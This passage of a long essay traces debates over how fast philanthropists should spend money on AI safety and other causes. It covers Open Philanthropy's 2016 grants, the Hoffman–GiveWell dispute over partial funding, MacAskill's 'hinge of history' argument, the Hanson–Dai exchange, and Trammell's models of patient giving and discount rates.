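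That choice covered all its causes together, and AI safety was in a different position. Open Philanthropy gave AI more senior staff time than any other focus area that year, but its AI grants came to about $11 million, roughly half of what it recommended for biosecurity. Half of the $11 million went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Another $2.4 million went to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, about $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute and $500,000 to MIRI.

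This was more money than AI Impacts estimated the whole AI safety field spent in 2016, though grantees usually spend a grant over more than a year. Grants of this kind also took a lot of work. Karnofsky had found that universities often needed more attention than other grantees, because they negotiated over overheads and various officials had to sign off. He could not avoid this work, because one of his main aims in AI was to create places for safety research in academia.

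In the same review, Karnofsky said he could not yet point to any tangible effect of the work, and explained this by calling AI risk "a very long-time-horizon cause." The phrase suggests he expected results to take a long time, but he did not use it to justify the small amount of money, which he attributed to the lack of projects and the staff time needed to create them.

### The dispute over partial funding

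Public debate focused less on AI than on GiveWell's top charities, which GiveWell had vetted and which needed money. Good Ventures could have met their funding needs in full but chose not to.

GiveWell gave a reason unrelated to saving. If Good Ventures paid for everything, GiveWell would have to stop recommending these charities to the public and would lose tens of millions of dollars a year from individual donors. It considered having Good Ventures wait until the end of the giving season and fill whatever gap remained, but then anyone who gave $1,000 would just be saving Good Ventures $1,000. It also considered having Good Ventures match individual donations dollar for dollar. That would encourage individuals to give, but their choices would then determine how much the foundation gave and to which charities.

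GiveWell settled on "splitting", in which Good Ventures commits to a fixed share whatever other donors do. It identified $24.9 million of needs so important that Good Ventures should cover all of them. It also took half of the about $89 million in needs that clearly beat cash transfers and would suit individual donors. It recommended that Good Ventures give the larger of the two figures, which was $44.4 million. GiveWell admitted that it chose one half largely because the figure was simple and did not look like the result of forecasting what individuals would give.

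Benjamin Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, a long series of blog posts, objected that it was hard to find any consistent belief that would lead Good Ventures to fund only part of what the top charities needed. If Good Ventures had better uses for its money, he argued, it should give them nothing. If it had no better use, the charities deserved the money, and the only reason to hold back was that other donors would do something even worse with theirs. Hoffman thought partial funding treated GiveWell's donors as opponents whom Good Ventures had to manoeuvre into paying, and gave GiveWell a conflict of interest, because it advised both Good Ventures and those donors.

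Hoffman also denied that money was tight. In 2015, GiveWell estimated that its top charities were likely to need $96.4 million between them, and saw only a 5% chance that they could use more than $227.5 million. The higher figure was about 2% of a $10 billion fortune. As Hoffman noted, this was less than the expected investment return, and less than the law would have required Good Ventures to pay out if all the money had been in the foundation. He was right that the 5% cap did not affect the decision, since GiveWell itself said it had not needed to apply the cap.

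GiveWell could reply that it cared about future donations as well as this year's. Someone who gives to a bednet charity every year for 20 years is worth more than one contribution from Good Ventures, and GiveWell expected individual giving to grow greatly. A funder can want to keep such donors without thinking of them as opponents. This reply depends on GiveWell's prediction that full funding would drive individual donors away, which it had not tested. When a reader suggested trying different approaches in different years, Karnofsky doubted that a year or two of data would change his mind, because his worry was about the long run.

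Hoffman's objection became stronger in December 2016, when Karnofsky tentatively concluded that the last dollar would do more good than a dollar given to the top charities. He acknowledged that this conclusion, taken alone, meant Good Ventures should give those charities as little as possible. He still recommended $50 million, about the same as at the end of 2015, and said that coordination with other donors had played no part in setting the figure. For comparison, GiveWell (2017) tracked $91.6 million in gifts that its top charities received in 2016 as a direct result of its research.

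He defended the $50 million as a matter of caution. He thought worldview diversification, Open Philanthropy's policy of putting substantial money behind each of several moral outlooks it found plausible, could justify only the first $10–20 million. He justified the rest by what he called conservatism. If Good Ventures acted on its best guess each time, its yearly gifts to these charities could swing by more than $100 million whenever he changed his mind, and neither the charities nor other donors could plan. He also distrusted his own reasoning when it led him toward putting everything into speculative work such as AI safety, and would not have felt he was acting ethically if he gave nothing to people in extreme poverty.

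The argument about swings is convincing, because his best guess had reversed within a year. It explains why Good Ventures kept giving about as much as before, but not why that amount was right. The only basis for the amount was the 50% split of 2015.

Hoffman's advice on AI safety was close to what Open Philanthropy was doing. Hoffman wrote that a donor who has only just heard of the problem should save the money or make only grants they can learn from, because the donor is getting better at choosing. If human-level AI is a few decades away, the donor should then spend most or all of the money before it arrives.

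He also showed that adding to a reserve does much less good once it reaches a certain size. In his example, two emergencies each have a 5% chance of happening within ten years, and each would take $100 million to deal with. Dealing with the more serious one would save a million lives, and dealing with the other would save 100,000. Any $100 million left over goes to GiveDirectly, where it does as much good as saving 1,000 lives. The first $100 million in reserve saves an expected 55,652 lives. The second saves only about 1,248, because the donor needs it only if both emergencies happen.

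Karnofsky's sketch has a similar weakness. The last dollar is the one Good Ventures gives after all the others, so if the fund holds $10 billion, a cause that can use $2 billion very well does little to raise the last dollar's value. The sketch works only if the favoured cause is still five times as good as the top charities after absorbing nearly all the other money. Karnofsky found this easiest to imagine for scientific research, which can absorb very large sums. AI safety received about $11 million in Open Philanthropy grants in 2016 and would have had to grow enormously to absorb as much.

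Hoffman considered keeping money as much a funding decision as making a grant, and he wanted Good Ventures to judge both by the same standard. Karnofsky admitted that he had neglected that side of the question. In 2016, he had spent nearly all the time he set aside for the subject on coordination with other donors, partly because critics kept raising it. He now thought the value of the last dollar mattered more, and he planned to work on it properly in 2017.

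## The dispute over whether the present is unusually important, 2019

Karnofsky's last-dollar sketch compared a grant today with better uses for the money that might turn up later. In September 2019, MacAskill asked a more general version of the question in an Effective Altruism Forum essay, "Are we living at the most influential time in history?" If money can do more good at some later time, donors who care about the long run have a reason to save for it. Many of them assumed that money would do more good now. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that we live "during the hinge of history", though he asserted this in his books without arguing for it.

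### MacAskill's argument

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), a revised version of the essay, MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do by directly spending a unit of resources then. This depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer may once have had the chance to change humanity's whole future, but if he could not have known it, he had little influence in this sense. People in the future may therefore have more influence than donors today, even with worse opportunities, if they know more. Suppose a good choice is worth 1 and a bad one nothing, and a donor has a 60% chance of choosing well while a successor would have an 80% chance. The expected value is then 0.6 if the donor chooses and 0.8 if the successor does, so the donor should accept a loss of up to 0.2 to pass the money on.

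Donors who invest their money and wait can have far more to give later. At 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. MacAskill also considers the donor's share of the world economy, which grows too. If investments grow one percentage point a year faster than the economy, that share rises about sevenfold over the same period.

The 17,000-fold figure suits a donor who wants to buy something whose price stays the same. The sevenfold figure is a better guide for a donor who competes with other people to shape the future, for example by lobbying governments over a new technology. Hoeijmakers guessed that a careful donor has a 2% chance each year of losing the money or the fund's purpose. At that rate, the chance of keeping both for 200 years is under 2%. The competing donor's expected share then falls from seven times its starting size to about 0.13 times, and spending now is better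 even if the present is an ordinary time. The same risk only reduces the 17,000-fold gain to about 300-fold.

MacAskill's main argument against the present being the most influential time is about base rates. If civilisation lasts a billion years, there will be ten million centuries. Someone with no reason to favour any of them would start by giving this century a one in ten million chance of being the most influential, and would need extraordinary evidence to conclude that it probably is.

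He also argues that earlier generations knew so little about how to improve the long-run future that they would have done better to invest their money for people today. *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) gives the example of bednets, which a donor 200 years ago could not have known to fund because nobody knew about germs. If each generation should have saved for the next, perhaps this one should too. Trammell, an economist, used this inference in his case for investing for centuries.

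This second argument has a weakness, because it relies only on a trend in knowledge. If AGI settles how the future goes, people who live after it will know far more than today's donors but will have much less left to decide.

MacAskill accepts that there are strong arguments that this century is unusually influential, but does not think they are strong enough to overcome the low starting point. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper concludes that the case for investing "remains strong". MacAskill, like Cotton-Barratt, counts recruiting people who share the donor's aims as investment, so a donor could accept his conclusion and still make some of the grants Open Philanthropy was making.

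### The choice of starting point

Ord replied that MacAskill had chosen the wrong prior, the probability assigned before looking at the evidence. He thought earlier centuries should get more weight than later ones, because an event that settles the future, such as extinction, can happen only once. Nobody knows how likely such an event is in a typical century, but if it is fairly likely, it will probably happen early.

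Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate an unknown chance like this. If something has not happened in n periods, the rule gives a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2) that it happens in the next one. The table compares this rule with equal weighting. The last column shows the result if someone then finds evidence that is 100 times as likely if this is the decisive century as if it is not.

| Starting assumption | Chance before the evidence | Chance after it |
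|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for 10 million centuries | 0.00001% | 0.001% |
| Equal chances for 10,000 centuries | 0.01% | 1% |
| Laplace's rule, counting 2,000 centuries of human existence | 0.05% | 5% |
| Laplace's rule, counting 100 centuries since farming began | 1% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule, counting 2 centuries since industrialisation | 25% | 97% |

Given the same evidence, one person ends up almost certain that this is the decisive century and another almost certain that it is not. The last row is an overstatement, though. Someone who starts counting at industrialisation chose that date because the world changed then, and should not use that change again as evidence. Also, the rule gives the probability that the decisive event happens this century, but the best time to influence it might be somewhat earlier.

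Equal weighting suits some events better than others. In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, which is loosely based on an argument of Ord's, Scott Alexander accepts it for asteroid strikes. If humans have existed for 300,000 years, the chance that the largest strike in that time falls within a given 100-year life is 0.03%. But apocalyptic weapons depend on technology, so they were much more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in a century around 184,500 BC.

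Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought MacAskill's main argument was deeply flawed. He credited some of his points to the researcher Carl Shulman, who had replied to the original essay. Their central objection was that people today already know they live very early in any long future. If a person were equally likely to live in any of ten million centuries, the chance of living in the first 2,000 would be only 0.02%, yet we do live in them. A prior that ignores this omits one of the few things we know for certain about our position.

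Being early matters because a long future is likely only if the risk of extinction falls. At a constant 1% risk per century, the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who expects civilisation to last for millions of centuries must expect the risk to drop almost to zero, so that most of the danger comes early. The long future that makes MacAskill's prior so low is therefore also a reason to think that early centuries are special.

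MacAskill agreed that the evidence should move people a very long way from the prior, and gave the current rate of economic growth as the main reason. Karnofsky later explained in his blog series on the *most important century* that growth this fast cannot last another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, the economy would by then be about 10⁸⁶ times its present size, and the galaxy does not contain enough atoms to support that. So at most about 100 more centuries can grow as fast as this one. If the most influential century is one of these fast-growing centuries and each is equally likely, this one has about a 1% chance.

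That is at the top of the 0.1% to 1% range MacAskill has given for the present century. His paper contains no such figures, and Snodin thought this a shame in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is about the prior and how much is about the evidence. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen later criticised both of MacAskill's arguments and found his definition of influence ambiguous.

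MacAskill also replied that a hugely influential century is not enough to justify spending, because the next one might be more influential still. This is true, but how the centuries rank has little to do with what a donor should do. The donor should spend now if the only better time is 100,000 years away and no fund could last that long. If this is the best century by a small margin, the donor may still do better to invest for the second best. The decision depends on how much better or worse a later time is than the present, compared with how much the money would have grown or shrunk by then.

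### What AGI adds to the argument

MacAskill describes two views on which the present would be unusually important. On the first, humanity can now destroy itself but has not yet learned to control the danger. On the second, associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, AI more capable than people will soon let whoever controls it lock in their values for the rest of history.

The first view does not depend on AGI, since nuclear weapons and engineered diseases could be enough. But AI accounts for much of the danger in Ord's estimates. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at about one in ten. Without AI, roughly one in fifteen would remain. Someone who thought AGI was centuries away would therefore still have a case for spending now, but a weaker one, and mostly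 for work on other risks.

For AI safety, whether spending or saving is better depends on how likely AGI is to arrive this century. Suppose that safety money is useful only in the century when AGI arrives. If a donor thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI this century and spreads the other 80% evenly over the next ten, each of those centuries gets 8%. This century is then 2.5 times as influential as the next. On MacAskill's assumption about returns, however, a century of saving would multiply the donor's share of the world economy by 2.7, so saving is slightly better. If the chance of AGI this century is 50%, each later century gets 5%, this century is ten times as influential as the next, and spending within it is much better.

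This does not settle whether a donor in 2019 should have spent or saved. Someone certain that AGI would arrive in 2080 would consider this the decisive century, but could invest until 2060, have about 7.4 times as much money, and spend it over the 20 years before AGI. MacAskill's argument is mainly about whether to hold money for centuries, while Moskovitz and Tuna, who meant to give within their lifetimes, had to choose between decades. MacAskill's essay appeared after Good Ventures had been giving slowly for several years, so it cannot explain how the slow giving began.

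### Hanson's case for waiting and Dai's reply

Hanson made a case for waiting that applies to decades as well as centuries. In a 2019 online exchange with Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, he said that AGI was not remotely close and that only a few people needed to work on the danger at that point. They could track the problem and tell everyone else if they saw signs of it coming. He argued that other resources should be saved, because they would grow and people would know more about the problem when they spent them.

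Hanson based his timelines on the economy. He argued that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century, and that if this continued, full AGI was a long way off. Dai quoted Christiano's rough estimate of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20. Hanson called these numbers crazily extreme and said he would happily bet against them. He also distrusted calls for more safety funding from people who were paid to work on safety. Dai answered that Christiano could probably earn more elsewhere and was spending his own money on other people's research.

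Hanson's advice depended partly on a late date for AGI, but he thought the important question was whether there would be enough warning to put a lot of resources into the problem. He made an exception for "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves so quickly that a small group takes control of the world before anyone else can react. Foom would come with few visible signs, so people would have to prepare for it well in advance. Otherwise, he expected the AI industry to notice problems and fix them, as other industries do.

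That exception could justify a lot of early spending. One participant pointed out that if AGI without foom would attract ten times as much funding, money given today should go towards the foom scenario. Under the logarithmic rule in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model, an extra dollar would do ten times as much good in the foom scenario, so foom would be the better target if its probability were above about 9%. This helps a donor choose which scenario to prepare for, but the donor could still save the money if preparation could wait.

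Dai thought safety work could not wait. Even if AGI was a century or more away, he said, the safest approaches seemed to require solving hard philosophical problems, which might take the whole century. He thought it would be pretty hopeless to start only when there was a clear ten-year warning. Hanson doubted that the philosophy would be much use, and expected useful work to begin once people could see what form the systems took. Dai asked why researchers could not do both.

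Much of their disagreement was about whether money can replace time. Hanson thought solving problems depends mostly on the total resources devoted to them. Another participant guessed that a software team's output is the time it spends multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers, because only part of a project can be divided among them.

Suppose AGI is 50 years away and a donor can pay 100 researchers throughout. If the donor instead invests the money at 5% for 40 years and spends it all in the last ten, the money will pay for about 1,300 researchers at today's salaries. On Hanson's view, investing is much better, since 500 researchers would do as much in ten years as 100 do in 50. On the logarithmic rule, the 1,300 would do less than a third as much in ten years as the 100 would in 50, and matching the 100 would take ten billion researchers. The rule was a guess about software,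 and safety research may be easier to divide. For instance, if the solution is a single insight that any small team might have, doubling the number of teams nearly doubles the chance of finding it, as long as that chance is small.

Dai also objected to saving for a reason that did not depend on when AGI would arrive. People in the field complained more often of a shortage of talent than of money, and he expected this to continue once the danger was obvious and more donors had joined. Saved money would then add to an already large pool, and each further dollar would do little good because it would still be hard to turn money into qualified researchers. But Dai said this was just as hard in 2019, and he accepted that a donor might do better to give to another cause.

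## The case for investing for decades or centuries, 2020 to 2021

Hanson and MacAskill had given general reasons why money might do more good later. Philip Trammell, the Oxford economist who wanted donors to consider waiting for centuries, tried to calculate how much they should save. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), he concluded that on standard assumptions a patient philanthropist should invest most of their money in most circumstances. He defined a patient philanthropist as one who values a benefit equally whenever it occurs, and who discounts the future only because they may have lost the money, or have no use for it, by then.

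Trammell's case depends on most people preferring to have things sooner, which leads the market to pay investors extra for waiting. In the 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he gave an example in which money grows by 7% in a year while doing a given amount of good becomes only 5% more expensive. At those rates, a donor who waits a century can do about 6.6 times as much good. He also mentioned that a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% of the price of owning it outright, so a patient buyer can get the use of the land from year 100 onwards for about 10% of that price.

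### How much a single funder should give each year

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024, revised from a 2021 working paper) starts from a standard economic model in which one donor funds a cause alone. Money earns a constant return r, and the donor discounts later benefits at a yearly rate δ. A third number, η, measures how fast the returns to spending diminish. When yearly spending doubles, the value of an extra dollar halves if η is 1 and falls to a quarter if η is 2.

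Under the best plan, an extra dollar is worth the same in every year after discounting, because otherwise the donor could gain by moving money from one year to another. A dollar held for a year grows by r, but its results then count for δ less. Spending therefore has to grow just fast enough for diminishing returns to cancel the gain from waiting, which means growing at (r − δ)/η a year. If the donor gives a fixed share of the fund each year, the fund and the spending both grow at r minus that share. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

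best yearly share = r − (r − δ)/η = (δ + r(η − 1))/η

| Return (r) | Discount rate (δ) | Diminishing returns (η) | Best share to give each year | Yearly growth in giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 2% | 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% | 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2 | 2.75% | 2.25% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2 | 5.25% | 4.75% |

When η is 1, the donor should give away a share equal to the discount rate, whatever the return. Trammell suggested this as a rule of thumb for ordinary times, but warned that the fund must then include the present value of any income the donor expects to give later. When η is 2, a higher return raises the share the donor should give away, because a donor who expects to be much richer later has more reason to give now.

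At a 5% return, GiveWell's 5% cap for Good Ventures would be the best permanent policy only for a donor whose discount rate is also 5%, whatever the value of η. GiveWell meant the cap to be temporary. A fully patient donor would choose 5% permanently only if the yearly risk of losing the money were large.

If η is below 1, there may be no best plan. With η at 0.5 and a return of 5%, there is none if the discount rate is 2.5% or less. Giving a smaller share each year is then always better than giving a larger one, but never giving anything is the worst choice.

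Trammell also gives a formula for the cost of spending at the wrong rate. The table applies it with η at 1. Each figure is the share of the fund that the donor could give up at the start and be no worse off, if they spent the rest at the right rate.

| Right yearly share | Donor gives 0.5% | Donor gives 2% | Donor gives 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 47% | 0% | 44% |
| 5% | 75% | 27% | 0% |

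The 99.9% figure is so high because it comes from compounding over a very long time. A fund that earns 5% a year and gives away 0.5% will, after two centuries, be thousands of times larger than one that gives away all of its 5% return. Nearly all the loss is therefore in the distant future, and the figure is only as believable as the assumption that returns and risks stay the same for centuries.

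### Why a patient funder may give nothing for a long time

Most causes have more than one funder, and funders differ in patience. Trammell cites a survey of the effective altruism community that included a question about time preference. Of the 377 people who answered the question, 44% did not discount later benefits for impatience, while 10% discounted them by 5% a year or more.

Suppose two funders have $1 billion each, the return is 5% and η is 1. The impatient funder has a discount rate of 5% and the patient one 0.5%. If each were the only funder, the impatient one would start by giving $50 million a year and the patient one $5 million. But each cares about total spending on the cause, whoever pays for it. The patient funder thinks the total is too high in the early years, so it holds its money back. The impatient funder saves nothing for the later years because it thinks they will already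 get too much. As a result, the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards.

In Trammell's model, even a tiny difference in patience between donors produces a complete split. The same happens when donors disagree slightly about which charities are best and each funds only its own favourites.

If both funders had to fix their plans at the same moment, the impatient one would give $55 million a year for 48 years. The patient one would then have $11 billion and would also start at $55 million a year. In reality the impatient funder acts first and knows that spending faster will force the patient funder to take over sooner, so it gives $62 million a year and runs out after 32 years. The patient funder then has only $5.1 billion and starts at $25 million a year, so total spending suddenly falls by about 60%. Trammell calls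 this a first-mover advantage for the impatient. In the 2024 version he proves that the advantage persists when the funders can watch each other and change their plans at any time.

The table shows how long the patient funder waits when it has a different share of the money.

| Patient funder's share of all the money | Wait if both fix their plans at once | Wait if the impatient funder acts first |
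|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 48 years | 32 years |
| 10% | 90 years | 73 years |
| 1% | 138 years | 120 years |

Waiting is most valuable to a small patient funder. Impatient funders already spend much more than it could add now, so diminishing returns mean its money would achieve little, whereas if it waits, it can pay for years that nobody else has provided for. Trammell shows that as the patient funder's share shrinks towards zero, a law requiring it to give away a fixed percentage each year becomes almost as bad for it as losing everything.

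Suppose that the patient funder has 1% of the money and the impatient funder gives 5% a year. On the assumptions above, the patient funder would give up all but a vanishingly small part of its fund to escape a rule that it must give 5% too. It would then let the remainder grow at 5% for more than 1,300 years, which no investment has ever done. It is plausible that the patient funder would give up something to escape the rule, but the amount is this large only because the model assumes an infinite horizon.

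Outcomes other than the split are also possible. Both funders would prefer to smooth out the sudden fall in spending, and Trammell proves that any arrangement they both prefer to the split can last if each threatens to return to the split when the other breaks the arrangement. In the 2020 paper, he considered a patient funder that pays impatient ones to save more, and found that it often does best to give nothing until it is rich enough to pay them on the scale it wants.

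AI safety fitted the model poorly. Good Ventures was by far the largest funder, so the argument for a small patient funder applied better to someone with $1 million who was watching Good Ventures spend. The model also assumes that no new funders appear, whereas MIRI and Dai both expected money to become more plentiful. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell discussed a similar case, in which a two-thirds chance that new like-minded money will make a long-term fund worthless cuts the fund's value to a third. He doubted that this alone would change the conclusion, since compounding over centuries multiplies money by far more than three. Over 20 years at 5%, though, money grows only 2.65-fold, and a third of that is 0.88 times the original sum. The prospect of new funders could therefore be enough to make giving now the better choice for a donor choosing between decades.

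Trammell argues that patient donors can have reason to wait even when the aim is to prevent extinction, whose effects last forever, because a private funder who holds back a grant now can make a larger one later. If the funder would have 2.65 times as much money in 20 years, even a perfectly patient donor should give now if a dollar now reduces the risk by more than 2.65 times as much as a dollar then. If a dollar now has less of an advantage than that, waiting reduces the risk more after year 20 but less before then, and a more patient donor is more willing to accept that trade-off. So whether a patient AI safety donor should wait depends on when the danger comes and how much early work reduces it.

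### Estimates of the discount rate

All these results depend on an estimate of the yearly chance that saved money does no good. In *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (2020), the independent researcher Michael Dickens tried to estimate this chance from its components.

| What could go wrong | Dickens's yearly estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.0013% to 0.26% | Published estimates of the risk |
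| AI makes money useless | 0.1% to 2.97% | Estimates of AI extinction risk at the low end, forecasts of AGI at the high end |
| A government seizes the money | 0.05% to 0.1% | Communist revolutions in Russia and China, out of 23 countries since 1900 |
| An institution fails or changes its purpose | About 0.5% | How often nations cease to exist, and Trammell's guess about foundations |
| An individual donor loses interest | About 10% | Surveys of people in effective altruism |

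For an institution, the first four rows add up to between about 0.65% and 3.8% a year, with some double counting because AI may cause extinction. If η is 1, this total is also the best share to give away each year. If η is 2 and the return is 5%, the best share is between 2.8% and 4.4%.

AI makes up more than three-quarters of the highest total and only about 15% of the lowest. The high figure for AI combines forecasters' 50% chance of AGI by 2043 with the assumption that AGI always makes money useless, either by killing everyone or by ending scarcity. Dickens thought this assumption too strong, because people or AI systems might well keep using the money afterwards. The total therefore depends heavily on both when a donor expects AGI and what they think money would be worth once it exists.

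Dickens also doubted that a high risk of extinction could last for thousands of years. A donor who expects the risk to fall should give faster now and slow down later. It is less clear how much faster, since in one model Dickens tried, the best rate of giving today was barely above the long-run rate, while in another it equaled today's discount rate.

Dickens left out partial losses, such as a government taking half of a fund, because the owner can earn the money back. A commenter objected that two chances of losing half should be about as bad as one chance of losing everything. Dickens replied that in the standard model, having nothing to spend is infinitely bad. He did not consider that realistic, but it makes the equations solvable, and rough calculations without that assumption gave about the same recommended spending. A donor planning for real risks should probably count the chance of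 losing half.

### Keeping the money and its purpose

The 0.5% for institutions is based on little evidence. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he had looked only briefly at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years that were meant to last and had fairly clear values. He found that they tended to keep to their purpose for around 200 years. Medieval religious orders, for example, would take vows of poverty but have palaces two centuries later. Family trusts did badly, but he excluded them because they were unlike anything a large foundation would set up.

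Such a list probably makes institutions look more durable than they are, because the ones that failed early are easier to forget. The survivors may also have changed their purpose. A commenter on *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* observed that many institutions have lasted for centuries only by completely changing their values, and that the Catholic Church now promotes quite different things than it did in the eleventh century. If so, counting how often nations or churches disappear underestimates the rate of value drift.

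Plausible yearly failure rates give very different chances that a fund will last a century with its purpose intact. The chance is 61% at a yearly rate of 0.5%, but 13% at 2%, the rate Hoeijmakers guessed for a careful donor.

Trammell thought that uncertainty about the rate was a reason to save. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. A fund with the average rate, 1.05%, would have a 12% chance of surviving 200 years. But the chance is 82% at a rate of 0.1% and under 2% at a rate of 2%, which averages to 42%. The possibility that funds are very durable therefore counts for more than the possibility that they are fragile. This strengthens the case for saving over centuries but makes almost no difference over 20 years.

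A fund can also fail by sticking too closely to its original purpose. ScotsCare, a charity founded hundreds of years ago for poor Scots in London, may now have too few of them to spend its money on. A strict charter that heirs can enforce in court makes drift less likely but preserves the founder's mistakes, while a loose one lets trustees justify any spending they like as the best use of the money. MacAskill had suggested a committee that replaces one member at a time, so that each new member has to convince people who remember the original aim. Nobody has tested this over the periods Trammell had in mind.

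An individual's plan to give later is much more likely to fail than an institution's. If a donor has a 10% chance each year of losing interest, the formula with η at 1 implies that they should give about 10% of their savings each year or hand the money to an institution that will last longer. For donors who want to wait longer than a lifetime, *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a forum post on saving to help the global poor, suggests the Patient Philanthropy Fund of Founders Pledge, the charity where Hoeijmakers did his research. Another option is to set up a trust, though the post warns that both carry risks.

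Governments may also force such funds to spend sooner. In the United States, donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set money aside for charity before choosing where it goes, held almost $150 billion by 2020. In 2021 two senators introduced a bill to make them pay out faster. Trammell defends slow payouts in his paper, arguing that a patient donor may rationally hold money back while others spend too quickly. In the interview he said that charitable trusts in the United States and Britain could avoid the 5% payout rule for foundations, but that Britain had considered introducing a payout rule.

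The deeper worry is that if patient funds grew to own a large part of the economy, governments would be tempted to take the money. Trammell recalled that Islamic charitable endowments called waqfs once owned between a tenth and a third of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, and that many eventually lost their property to the state or in the First World War. He suggested that many donors each hold a modest fund instead of building one enormous one, and that rich funds could spend more on protecting themselves.

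In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, a forum post from December 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued that if patient foundations tried to accumulate as much wealth as simple extrapolation implies, the chance that countries would outlaw them is about 100%. Bouchard was just as sure that the foundations would contribute to plutocracy or authoritarian rule if they remained legal. Trammell replied that these considerations might outweigh his central point about people's impatience, but probably do not. He had already said that his argument allows for a significant annual risk of expropriation.

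That is true while the risk stays constant, because the formula adds it to δ. If the risk grows with the size of the fund, the largest fortunes are the least likely to survive, and waiting for centuries looks so good because of those fortunes. Splitting the money helps only if governments respond to each fund separately, since a law covering all patient funds would apply to small ones too. Neither problem is likely to matter much for a donor who plans to wait 20 years.

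### Early projects that compound

The strongest alternative to investing in shares is investing in people and ideas. Trammell accepted in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues that recruitment can count as investment, but only if the recruits save too. If a donor spends $1 million recruiting people who then spend everything the following year, the donor has only delayed the spending by a year. He also pointed out that recruitment mostly redirects money that already exists. The people easiest to recruit are often those who would have done something similar anyway, so a group can overestimate the returns on recruitment.

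Research that makes everything the community does afterwards 1% more effective is similarly like an investment, but its value has to grow faster than the stock market to beat waiting. Trammell gave the example of a question that will take 20 years to answer and matters only for a decision in year 100. A donor can wait until year 80 to start and pay for far more research, since $1 million growing at 5% a year would by then be about $50 million. The exception is research that would change when donors should spend, which has to come first.

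Wiblin objected that research done now may also bring forward all the later research that builds on it. Trammell answered that the early work would still have to speed up progress by more than the interest rate, and keep doing so. Some early safety grants may well have met this condition for a while. The example with 80 years to spare also doesn't suit AI safety, because few people in the field thought they had that long.

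Cotton-Barratt thought the argument for patience did not carry over directly to donors who want to influence the long-term future. He leaned towards spending in general, but he was slightly more in favour of saving for people who thought the decisive time was near than for people with a longer horizon. This may be because a patient donor's best investment is in research and recruitment, which take time to produce results, while someone expecting a crisis within a few decades also wants cash ready for it.

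### Whether good gets more expensive faster than money grows

Much of the recent dispute has been about global poverty, where both sides can at least estimate prices. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares income growth among the world's poor with investment returns. Income at the world's 10th percentile grew by 2.62% a year over 35 years, while shares earned about 5.2% a year after inflation over 125 years. At these rates, if the benefit of a dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income, investing a gift for 20 years before giving it does about 1.6 times as much good as giving it today.

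The result depends heavily on η, which measures how fast the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. The post used an η of 1, but GiveWell sometimes uses 1.59. For a small gift, the higher value cuts the gain over 20 years from about 64% to 21%. A 1% yearly chance of losing the money would almost exactly cancel the remaining gain. The calculation also covers only cash transfers, and the best health charities might run out of unfunded work in the meantime.

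Bouchard imagined a donor with $10 billion who either gives it to GiveWell's top charities now or invests it at 7% for a century. Giving now saves about 1.8 million lives, at $5,500 each. Investing leaves the donor with $8.68 trillion after a century. But if the poorest countries are then as rich as the United States is today, and saving a life there costs $7.5 million, that money would save only about 1.2 million lives.

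In this example, the price of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year while the money grows by 7%. Because of this half-point difference, the money saves fewer lives the longer it is invested. Another participant replied that the case for waiting holds as long as one large region stays poor. Trammell answered that his argument requires only that giving at some later date be better than giving now, and that this date need not be 100 years away. He thought this likely for as long as most other funders were impatient.

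Bouchard also objected on moral grounds. Poor people could invest the money themselves, and if they would rather spend it, a foundation that holds it back is overriding their choice. Trammell replied that people care less about their descendants than about themselves, so a donor who cares about both should be more patient than the recipients want. They disagree about whose preferences count, which modeling cannot settle. Bouchard's objection is weaker in AI safety, where a donor who saves is not withholding cash from an identifiable person.

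Bouchard's last objection was to the numbers themselves. In one forecasting exercise, asking a question slightly differently had changed people's answers by a factor of about 750,000. Bouchard thought that an argument relying on such guesses should go no further, and that assumptions about AGI were among those nobody can model with real data. But a donor who refuses to guess must still choose a spending rate, and giving everything now also assumes something about the future. It is better to test how much the answer changes with the guess. For AI safety it changes a lot, and nobody has measured the cost of reducing the risk, as people have for saving a life.

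### Extinction risk and the expectation that AI would come soon

When Wiblin suggested a 1% yearly chance of human extinction, he was surprised by how little it changed Trammell's answer. The risk adds one percentage point to the discount rate. If η is 1, a donor who would have given 0.5% of their money each year should give 1.5%. If η is 2, the yearly share rises only from 2.75% to 3.25%.

Trammell thought it seemed strange to treat a risk only as a reason for a higher discount rate, because people imagine a risk they can reduce. He agreed with the example of deadly rays from space that nobody could block, which would make saved money less likely to be useful but offer nothing special to spend it on today. If donors can reduce a risk, especially permanently, they have an unusually valuable opportunity, and that is a much stronger reason to spend now than the risk's effect on the discount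 rate.

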